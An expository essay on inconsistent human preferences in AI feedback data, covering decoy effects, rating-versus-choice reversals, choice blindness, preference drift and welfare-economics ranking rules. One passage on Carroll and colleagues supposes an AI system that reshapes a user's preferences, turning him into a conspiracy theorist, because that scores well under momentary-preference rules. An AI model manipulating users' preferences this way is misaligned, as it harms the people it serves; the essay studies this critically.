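One explanation for the effect is that people judge options by their rank on each attribute. Without the decoy, A ranks first for brevity and second for detail, and B is the reverse, so they tie. The decoy pushes A to third for detail but leaves B's ranks unchanged. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that a model of this kind can reproduce the attraction effect even if the person considers the same attributes throughout.

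If a user picks A over B when they see only those two, but picks B when the decoy is also shown, no single ordering fits both choices. An analyst who shows only two responses at a time would miss this effect. This effect matters when a developer collects feedback in one interface and uses it in another, for example by collecting choices between two responses and then offering the user four.

The analyst shows the user A and B twice, once with a decoy that favors A and once with a decoy that favors B, with other questions in between. Someone who picks between A and B at random will follow both decoys a quarter of the time, so one pair is not enough to show an effect. With five pairs, they would follow both decoys on at least four only 1.6% of the time. Testing five pairs takes ten choices.

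A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the decoy may have been poorly chosen. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites experiments in which the effect on people disappeared or reversed when the decoy was in the wrong place. It also notes that an option worse than both originals has little influence, so such an option is a useful control. Most research on the effect concerns shopping, but *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) examines it in people using search engines, who, like users comparing AI outputs, choose between pieces of text.

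### Comparing ratings with choices

People's answers sometimes depend on how they are asked to respond. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that a person may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. This is called a preference reversal. The equivalent for a chatbot user would be choosing response A over response B but rating B higher.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether two kinds of feedback on language model responses agree. People rated responses from 1 to 7 or chose between two responses, with an option to call them equal. For 500 pairs, the ratings and choices disagreed about 60% of the time.

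This figure greatly overstates how often people reverse their preferences. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. The ratings and the choices also came from different people, with 13 annotators in each group. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's choices agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore explain many of the reversals.

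Whether people chose between responses or rated them may have changed what they paid attention to. In one case, annotators who chose preferred a dense response to a dull one, while those who gave ratings marked the dense one down for being dense. The method also affected which model looked better. One reward model learned from choices and another from ratings, and each selected the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the choice-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.

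Tied ratings may only mean that the scale is too coarse to show a preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs that had equal helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. But a forced choice can create a winner where there is almost no preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two AI judges often changed their choices on questions where their ratings of the two responses were nearly the same. Repeating the choice can distinguish a slight preference from an arbitrary pick, because a real preference should produce the same winner more often than not.

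For a single user, this check requires only six judgments beyond the 15 comparisons, because rating six responses one at a time implies an answer to every comparison. The analyst should ignore small gaps between ratings. When readers in Broukhim and colleagues' study called two responses a tie, their ratings differed by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 41.7 when they picked a winner. A few disagreements between ratings and choices are normal, since a user who makes errors in 20% of choices would contradict even perfectly accurate ratings in three of 15 on average.

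Ratings can never form a cycle, so they can't show that a user whose choices form a cycle has a consistent ordering. The ratings may only hide the inconsistency.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden. In PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings rather than choices between two responses.

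They used embeddings to find pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same response. In the rest, the person was usually rating a different response, so a different score might be appropriate. An appendix reports an inconsistency rate of 54.9% at the same similarity cutoff, based on 43,933 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

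The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt really is more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks for a more graphic story about animal abuse. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. If those ratings were not counted as inconsistent, the rate would be about 20%.

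To find clearer cases in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only those in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. They classified the remaining 44 cases by cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
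| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also couldn't observe why anyone's rating changed. They classified cases largely by content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They then found that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes and presented this as support for their categories. But classifying cases by that reasoning made the result almost inevitable.

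A person may also rate the same greeting differently depending on the responses shown with it. In PRISM, people see several responses at once, so a standard reply to "Hello" could look poor next to a warmer one and good next to a strange one. The ratings would then reflect a context effect, and the person might still consistently prefer warm greetings.

Three of the seven pairs in PluriHarms test the effect of wording, because they make essentially the same request in different words. On these pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

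The reactor prompts had different average scores, 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording had an effect. The two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app had almost the same average, but 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, which is consistent with random error. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so we don't know how far apart the ratings would have been with identical wording.

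Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators would change the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. More consistent annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

However, nobody is asked the same question twice for this measure. Annotators who carefully distinguish mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will look inconsistent, while those who give every prompt in the theme a similar score will look consistent. The 18.6% therefore shows that harm labels depend heavily on whose ratings a developer keeps, but not that the removed ratings were meaningless. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 labels,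 and using only the less consistent half changed 11.

### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Wu tested whether people notice when someone else reverses their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page that showed only the response they had picked. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, with a heading that said they had selected it as the better one.

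People failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none of their four. One participant chose between explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Earlier experiments found the same effect, called choice blindness, when people chose between photographs of faces. People noticed more swaps, between a third and a half, when the subject was their own moral and political attitudes.

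But someone could miss a swap and still make the same choice if they saw both responses again. The page showed only one response, so to notice the swap, people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked a moment earlier. Wu didn't repeat the comparisons and lists the stability of choices over time as a question for future work.

People's explanations suggest that many of their original preferences persisted. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation still matched the response the person had originally picked, while in 21% it matched the substitute. In 35.5%, it was too vague to match to either. Some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so, since nine who hadn't objected to any described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

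Wu then tested how reversed choices affect a reward model, using a public dataset of 160,800 human choices between AI responses and reversing between 10% and 50% of them at random. Reversing 16.3% of the choices halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected responses, while a larger model's gap halved at 32.6%. The small model's accuracy on unaltered choices fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of choices were reversed and 4.5 points when 30% were, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the problem.

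A smaller gap is not necessarily a problem. Suppose a user picks A over B 88% of the time, a score gap of 2 in the Bradley–Terry model. If 16.3% of the records are reversed, the recorded rate falls to about 76% and the gap to about 1.1, but A still scores higher and would do so until half of the records were reversed. Random reversals should therefore shrink the gaps well before they change the order, at least when data are plentiful. With only a few dozen choices from one user, they can easily change the order too.

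Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of selection shrank as more choices were reversed, and disappeared at 50%, where the choices are pure noise and a model can't learn anything from them. Yet even the model trained at 50% gave its selections higher and higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, so its scores didn't reveal that it had failed.

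Wu also found that reversing the 30% of choices with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real errors also tend to fall on close pairs, but someone who is undecided about a pair would pick each response about half the time, which is much less harmful than reversing every close pair, as Wu did.

### Reading and listening

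It isn't obvious whether hearing responses instead of reading them should change which ones people prefer. Broukhim and colleagues compared the two using 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses. One group read the responses, and another heard a synthetic voice read the same words. About nine people in each group rated each response. The two groups preferred the same response on 53 prompts, about as many as expected by chance, though they agreed more often when both had clear preferences.

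Two groups of readers might also have disagreed on many prompts, especially when the responses were close. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals, listening still changed preferences by different amounts on different prompts. A typical change was about 13 points on the 100-point scale, with no overall shift toward either response. Groups disagreed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

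Broukhim and colleagues found that readers more often mentioned detail when explaining their choices, while listeners more often mentioned helping the user. Longer responses also had less of an advantage when people heard them. A person can coherently prefer a detailed answer in text and a short one in speech, because a listener can't skim. Since different people read and listened, the study can't show how many individuals have preferences that differ this way. A developer would need to collect the same user's choices in both formats before applying choices about text to a voice assistant.

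### Whether a better error model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that developers don't need to separate these causes, because a more flexible statistical model could absorb them. For position, this works well. The analyst can add a number, b, for the advantage of being on the left:

P(A over B, with A on the left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + b))

The position term b is added when A is on the left and subtracted when A is on the right. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and b is 0.5, the user picks A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. One user's choices are too few to estimate b precisely, but a population model can supply a starting value. The same approach works for wording if the software records which version each user saw and varies it independently of the responses.

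Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, and that it is often reasonable to treat someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A. But they argue that developers should treat unstable answers according to their cause, by discarding non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the interface if people misunderstand the task. They also argue that standard models of error can't easily handle inconsistency that leans in one direction, as when less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings. This second argument is weaker, because their measure of inconsistency may reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts.

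The first argument is stronger. A flexible model can learn that a user prefers A under one wording and B under another, but this doesn't determine which preference a personalized system should follow. If the model gives two responses equal scores, the scores don't show whether the user has compared them and likes them equally or has no opinion about either. The checks also wouldn't detect a consistent misreading, since a user who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass all of them.

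## Telling a changed preference from an unstable one

If a user changed their mind once, they had a clear ordering before the change and a different one after it, but a user who wavers may never have had a clear ordering. Pooling all of a user's choices can produce the same cycles in both cases, so the analyst also needs to look at when the user made each choice.

### Two consistent periods

Suppose a user goes through the minimal design with six explanations of compound interest, labeled A (simplest) to F (most technical). For the first three sessions, the user is a beginner and always picks the simpler explanation. The user then takes a finance course and, from session 4 onward, always picks the more technical one.

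| Sessions | Choices |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | A over F, B over E, C over D, A over E, D over F, B over C, A over D, C over E, B over F |
| 4–5 | C over A, D over B, F over E, B over A, F over C, E over D |

Together, these 15 choices contain six circular triads, one more than random choices would produce on average. In session 6, the user also reverses all three repeated comparisons. This pattern looks like guessing, although the user never made an error.

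Splitting the record after session 3 removes every cycle, but short records are easy to fit. The choices of a user who chose by coin flip would fit one ordering in sessions 1–3 and another in sessions 4–5 about 39% of the time. If the analyst tried every break between sessions and kept the best one, that figure would rise to about 62%. To find out whether the user's preferences changed, the analyst has to show the user some of the same comparisons again.

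Showing them twice isn't enough. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, explain that it takes at least three rounds of answers to separate lasting change from temporary wavering. If changes last, a person's latest answer is the best guide to the next one. If people only waver around a fixed position, the earlier answer is just as useful, and the average of the two predicts best. Their model combines both possibilities:

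expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is 0.5 if no change lasts, and moves toward 1 as more changes last. Kiley and Vaisey fitted this model to 183 items from a US survey given to the same adults three times over four years, and found that most of the change they saw did not last.

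The same reasoning works for one user's choices. Suppose a user with a 20% error rate picks A over B in one session and B over A in a later one. If the user's preference changed in between, they will pick B the third time with 80% probability. If it never changed, either answer could have been the error, so the third answer is equally likely to be A or B. Telling 80% from 50% takes about 15 reversed pairs, each shown a third time.

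### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The largest study of this problem concerns moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, held about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

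For each repeated comparison, they calculated

response stability = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the comparison)

Someone who picks the same patient in eight out of ten showings has a response stability of 0.8. The paper describes response stability as the share of answers that deviate from the usual one, but the formula and the stated range of 0.5 to 1 show that it is the share that match. The measure slightly overstates the consistency of inconsistent people, because whichever answer they give more often counts as the usual one. With six showings, someone who chose by coin flip would average 0.66.

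On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most stable when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less stable when the features were evenly split. Answers were also less stable when people took longer or weighed more features. Keswani and colleagues argue that these links show the instability isn't just random noise. But random error also becomes more common as two options get closer, so the link with difficulty would appear even if people's preferences never changed. The response stability measure also pools repeats from the same session with repeats days apart, so it can't distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

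They therefore used a second measure, model stability. For each person and session, they fitted a model to the 60 choices and used it to predict 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is how often the predictions from two sessions agree, corrected for chance in the same way as Amidei's transitivity score. If two sessions' models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

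A low value doesn't necessarily mean a person changed, because two models fitted to different sets of 60 choices will disagree somewhat anyway. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. This earlier, smaller study analyzed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. Models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed on 80 to 85% of comparisons. When a computer answered the same questions by a fixed rule, without errors, the models agreed on only 88 to 90%. More than half of the disagreement could therefore come from having so few choices per session, and random error could explain some of the rest.

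Boerstler and colleagues also found that instability was concentrated in close calls. In the larger experiment, response stability was about 99% when nearly everyone chose the same patient and 86 to 88% when people were divided. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice and, when they had to confirm an answer in a window, went back less than 2% of the time.

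### Why people's answers shifted

Keswani and colleagues split people into four groups at the median of each measure and looked for a different kind of change in each group.

| Response stability | Model stability | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| High | Low | 49 | Simplified in the same way, from a more complex start |
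| Low | High | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little change |
| Low | Low | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

Simplification is the clearest sign of a change in how people decided. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later choices. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case their earlier choices are a better guide. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which happened.

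The evidence that weights changed in the last group is weaker. The researchers kept a running total of the changes in each feature's importance from session to session, and that total can only rise, even if the changes are just noise in the fitted models.

People with less stable choices were also harder to predict. For models trained on one person's choices, the error rate was 0.16 higher on average in the group with low stability on both measures than in the group with high stability on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 0.05. Random error alone could produce these gaps, because it can't be predicted. But it would not make a model's predictions worse as its training data aged. In the least stable group, predictions did get significantly worse in this way for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. An appendix reports a similar decline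 in the most stable group, also for three sessions, so preferences probably did change somewhat in both groups.

### From patients to model responses

Response stability can be applied to any repeated choice, including one between two model responses. The 20% instability on the hardest comparisons matches the error rate from the three-day retest of chatbot responses, but the retest was small, so the match could be a coincidence. Model stability is much harder to apply. It requires a list of features that describe every option, and it needs about 60 choices per session, while the minimal design collects 18 in total.

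Chatbot users may also change their minds because they find out that a response was wrong, whereas participants in the kidney studies never learned how a patient fared. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks and asked them to rate their conversations with language models, then to reconsider 71 of the 182 conversations after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Most changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed them to checking sources or seeing outcomes. The sample is tiny, but revising a rating after learning something is different from wavering.

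Repeated use can change preferences too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a model that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings showed no such trend. A personalized system fitted to a user's first few choices could therefore overestimate how much that user will like a warm style later.

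People's general descriptions of what they want appear to last longer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 participants in the PRISM study two years later and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave. Although most now used AI far more often, 92% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, and the 47% who edited it mostly made small changes. But it is easier for people to agree with their own earlier statement than to reproduce it, and someone with a broad wish for accurate answers could still rank six responses in many ways.

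### Looking for a single break

With sparse feedback, an analyst can check for a change in four steps:

1. Choose about a dozen comparisons from the user's earliest sessions, preferably ones in which the user strongly favored one response. Show them again among new comparisons, with the positions randomized.
2. Repeat some comparisons within the same session to estimate the user's current error rate.
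3. Find the nearest ordering for the old answers and count how many of the new answers it contradicts. An ordering always fits the answers used to find it better than other answers, so simulate a user with one ordering and the same error rate to see how large a gap to expect.
4. If the old comparisons show many more reversals than the same-session repeats, show the reversed ones once more at a later date. After a lasting change, the user should mostly stick to the new answers.

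The reversals on different pairs should also begin at about the same time. Suppose a user sees one pair in six sessions and picks each response three times. Only two of the 20 possible sequences have a single switch, with three identical answers followed by three of the other kind. A user wavering at random would produce one of those two sequences 10% of the time, and would do so on two independent pairs only 1% of the time.

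Statisticians have formal methods for this search. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, use a Bradley–Terry model whose scores stay constant between breaks, and show that the accuracy of locating the breaks depends on how far apart they are and how large the changes are. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, extend the revealed preference test and derive the conditions under which choices reveal when a person's utility function changed. For pairwise choices without errors, the equivalent condition is that neither the choices before the break nor those after it contain a cycle.

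A few dozen choices can reveal only a large change. Suppose a user with a known error rate of 20% repeats 11 old comparisons. If the user's preferences hadn't changed, they would reverse at least seven choices only 3% of the time, so seven reversals would be good evidence of a change. A user whose preference had flipped on all 11 pairs would do so 74% of the time. But many changes affect only some pairs, and if each pair had a 50% chance of flipping, the test would detect the change only 27% of the time. With a 5% error rate, four reversals would be enough evidence, and the test would detect the same partial change 89% of the time.

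Even a well-designed test can't recognize every change. Kiley and Vaisey point out that if people make lasting changes between every round, the pattern looks like noise. Asking again can also affect the answers, either because people try to stay consistent or because the first question prompts them to form an opinion.

### Which preference to follow

Following a user's latest preference makes sense if, for example, the user has learned algebra and now wants derivations instead of two-sentence summaries. But a recent preference can also come from tiredness or a passing mood, and the system itself may have caused it.

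Experiments show that AI systems can cause such changes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them to one at random. Talking with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice over five days, and several of the changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the models were personalized.

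*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight rules for choosing which preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can influence them, and finds serious flaws in all eight.

| Rule | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Follow the person's initial preferences | Can lock the person into views they would have outgrown |
| Follow their preferences at each moment | Rewards the system for making them easier to satisfy |
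| Judge everything by their final preferences | Ignores their earlier objections to being influenced |
| Follow the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those preferences |
| Act only in ways that all their possible preferences favor over inaction | May leave the system with nothing it can do |

In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. His original self values the first exposure at −100, but his new self values each later one at +100. A system that scores each exposure by his preferences at the time therefore reaches a positive total by the third (−100 + 100 + 100 = +100), even though the original Bob would have rejected all of them.

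Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe this difference for a single user. A developer could estimate the average effect by randomly giving some users a version that doesn't adapt to them, but this wouldn't show what caused a particular user's change.

Knowing the cause wouldn't settle the question either. A chatbot that teaches someone algebra and so gives them a taste for derivations has influenced them too, just as the system that changed Bob influenced him. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story. The answer depends on whether the user changed for reasons they would accept, and a record of choices doesn't contain those reasons.

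The most direct remedy is to ask users about the change. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out to people where their answers conflict and collecting reasons as well as choices. Users may welcome this. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated personalization based on their explicit judgments and stated preferences as much more acceptable than personalization inferred from their behavior or background (74 against 53 out of 100). But someone like Bob would sincerely endorse his new preference, so asking can identify a passing mood more easily than a successful manipulation.

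## Recovering a usable ordering from inconsistent choices

Asking users about every contradiction would soon tire them, so a developer may have to work out a ranking from the choices alone. Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge what is better for a person whose choices conflict. Its methods give different results for the two users from the earlier example. Each user compared five responses and followed the ordering A, B, C, D, E except in one choice. User 1 picked E over A, and User 2 picked C over A.

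### Following the nearest ordering

The simplest method treats the nearest ordering as the user's real preference. Apesteguia and Ballester call this ordering the swaps preference because it minimizes their swaps index. For User 1 it is A, B, C, D, E. User 2 has three nearest orderings, one starting with A, one with B and one with C.

Apesteguia and Ballester also prove when the method recovers the true ordering of a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the person picks the better of any two options more often than the worse one, across all the menus that contain both, then the true ordering is a swaps preference. For pairwise comparisons, this means the person errs less than half the time on every pair. If the data cover every pair, the true ordering is the only swaps preference.

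When the choices are pairwise comparisons, the true ordering contradicts the fewest of them. Any other ordering has at least one pair of neighboring items in the wrong order. Swapping them affects only the choices between those two items, and since the person usually picks the better one, the swap reduces the number of contradicted choices. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the true ordering.

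The Bradley–Terry model meets the condition. So does a user who makes mistakes at a fixed rate, or one who makes more mistakes when choosing carefully takes too much effort. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumer purchases and show that the method can also work with presentation effects if they average out, which is another reason to randomize positions.

The condition can fail when a user overlooks good options. Suppose a user prefers A to B, but A is behind a "show more" link that the user opens only 30% of the time. The user will pick B in 70% of comparisons, so the swaps preference will rank B above A, and collecting more choices will make this wrong ranking look more certain.

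Sparse feedback raises a different problem, because the theorem is about how often a person picks each option. User 1 compared A with E only once and picked E. If the true ordering is A, B, C, D, E, User 1 picked the worse response in the only comparison of that pair, so the record doesn't meet the theorem's condition even though the nearest ordering is correct.

Another argument supports the same method for small records. Suppose the user makes independent errors at the same rate, e, on every pair. If an ordering contradicts k of the ten choices, the probability of those choices given that ordering is

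e^k × (1 − e)^(10 − k)

When e is below 50%, this is highest for the ordering that contradicts the fewest choices. The nearest ordering is therefore the most probable if all 120 orderings were equally likely beforehand.

Even the most probable ordering can be unlikely to be exactly right. With a 20% error rate, each additional contradiction makes an ordering four times less likely. User 1's nearest ordering contradicts one choice, and four other orderings contradict two each, so those four together are as likely as the nearest one. Across all 120 orderings, the nearest has a 30% chance of being exactly right. A has a 65% chance of being User 1's favorite response, and B has a 24% chance. If the error rate were 5%, A's chance would rise to 94%. For User 2, A, B and C each have about a 33% chance of being the favorite at the 20% error rate.

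This method overrules the user's choice of E over A, even though the user may have meant it. Some overruling is unavoidable because no ordering fits all ten choices, and the swaps index measures how much the method had to do. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend more cautious conclusions when the index is high. That advice doesn't help here, because the index is 1/10 for both users and so doesn't show that User 2's favorite is undecided.

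### Never overruling a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) start from the view that choices deserve respect in themselves, not as evidence of something else. They rank x above y only if the person never picks y when x is available. If the person has picked each while the other was available, the two remain unranked.

This rule applies across what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, which are features of a choice that may affect what people pick but shouldn't affect what is good for them. They suggest asking whether a feature concerns only the experience, in which case it isn't ancillary, or at least partly concerns the act of choosing. A user who needs a quick answer would still need one if somebody else chose the response, so that need isn't an ancillary condition. The position of a response on the screen is an ancillary condition, so a user who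 always picks the response on the left would leave every pair unranked after seeing it in both orders.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking can't contain a cycle if the data include a choice from every possible menu. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. The data would include the person's choice from a menu of all three. If they picked B, they picked it when A was available, so A can't rank above B. Picking A or C would rule out the cycle in the same way.

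Pairwise comparisons don't include that menu. With pairs alone, the rule ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, so it reproduces any cycle in the user's choices. Each of User 1's five responses ranks below at least one other, as does each of User 2's, so the method can't identify a best response for either user.

One more choice could change this. If User 2 sees A, B and C together and picks A, then C no longer ranks above A, and A becomes the only response with nothing above it. If the user picks B, then B comes out on top. Either choice removes User 2's only cycle. Guaranteeing that there are no cycles, whatever a user picks, requires choices from all 26 menus of two or more responses. With six responses, there would be 57 menus.

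Repeating a comparison also makes Bernheim and Rangel's rule less likely to rank the pair. If a user with a 20% error rate sees the same pair nine times, the better response has a 98% chance of winning most of the comparisons but only a 13% chance of winning all nine, so the rule would leave the pair unranked 87% of the time. Caliari (2023), in *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference*, makes the general criticism that rankings of this kind become less detailed as the data grow.

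Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they have proved that every other rule that never overrules a choice leaves at least as many options in contention as theirs does. They also let the analyst exclude choices that are a poor guide to welfare, if the analyst states why. For example, if User 1 picked E over A within half a second, the analyst might exclude that choice as a misclick.

The record would then have no comparison between A and E. The user would never have picked either one when the other was available, so under the definition each would rank above the other. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) avoids this by also requiring, for x to rank above y, that the user picked x at least once when y was available. With that requirement, A and E are unranked, and A is User 1's only response with nothing above it. Sparse feedback makes this requirement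 necessary because most pairs will be missing from the record.

### Checking each choice against the other responses

*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) proposes a rule that needs only pairwise comparisons. The rule keeps a preference for x over y if no third item z conflicts with it. If the user prefers z to x, they must also prefer z to y, and if they prefer y to z, they must also prefer x to z. The preferences that pass this check form the transitive core, which never contains a cycle when the user has compared every pair.

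For User 1, the preference for B over C passes because the user prefers A to both and prefers both to D and E. The preference for A over B fails because the user prefers E to A but not to B. Of the ten pairs, only B over C, B over D and C over D pass, so the transitive core ranks B, C and D in that order and leaves A and E unranked.

For User 2, all three preferences among A, B and C fail, since each conflicts with the user's choices involving the third response in the cycle. The other seven preferences pass. The resulting ordering puts A, B and C above D, and D above E, but doesn't rank A, B and C against each other.

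Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions. One condition is that the rule never ranks x above y if the user only ever picked y over x. Another is that it keeps every preference that isn't part of a cycle. That condition alone would not help with User 1, because all ten choices are part of a cycle. For example, the preference for B over C is part of the cycle from A to B to C to E and back to A. The rule can keep this preference because a further condition requires x to rank above y in the full set if it ranks above y in every set of three items.

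The rule seems too strict for User 1, because a single odd choice makes it discard seven of the ten preferences. The preference for E over A is involved in three conflicts, one through each of the other responses, while the preference for A over B is involved in only one, through E, yet the rule discards both. It also ranks fewer pairs for User 1 than for User 2, even though User 1 has a unique nearest ordering and User 2 doesn't.

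A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked can be safer than a complete one. User 1's transitive core has nothing above A, B or E. With the 20% error rate used earlier, the user's true favorite is among these three with a probability of 93%, compared with 65% for A alone. But a system that has to show one response can't use the transitive core to choose among them, and a random pick would be the favorite only 31% of the time. The rule also can't correct an error that creates no cycle. If a user's only error is to pick B over A, the transitive core will rank B first, as will every other method here.

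Missing comparisons are a more serious problem for sparse feedback. Suppose a user picks A over B and B over C but never compares A with C. These choices don't conflict, but applying the rule directly would rank nothing, because checking either preference requires the missing comparison. According to Nishimura, how to handle incomplete data reliably is an open question.

The transitive core is most useful when users can declare ties. Suppose four responses, A to D, have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the user ties any two whose scores differ by at most 1.2. The user ties A with B, B with C, and C with D, and picks A over C, A over D, and B over D. Five orderings fit the three strict choices. If the check treats tied responses as at least as good as each other, the transitive core returns only the correct ordering. For instance, it ranks A above B because the user prefers A to C but ties B with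 C. Nishimura proves a similar result for a continuous range of options. The result assumes that the user misses small differences but makes no random errors.

### Treating one user as several selves

*Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (Green and Hojman, 2007) explains inconsistent choices as a compromise between several orderings a person holds at once. An option is clearly better for the person only if all these orderings, or "selves", rank it higher.

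Suppose the compromise is a majority vote. Three selves with the orderings ABCDE, BCADE and CABDE would produce all ten of User 2's choices. All three rank A, B and C above D, and D above E. User 1's choices could come from three selves with the orderings ABCDE, EABCD and BCDEA, which agree only in ranking B above C and C above D. In both cases, the unanimous ranking is the same as the transitive core.

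But other selves could explain the same choices. Adding one self with the ordering ABCDE and another with the reverse ordering doesn't change the result of any vote, because the two always cancel out. But they disagree about every pair, so there is no pair on which all five selves agree. Adding them would also remove the unanimous ranking of a user whose choices were perfectly consistent. Bernheim and Rangel raise a related objection, that Green and Hojman's approach need not match the standard analysis even for consistent choices.

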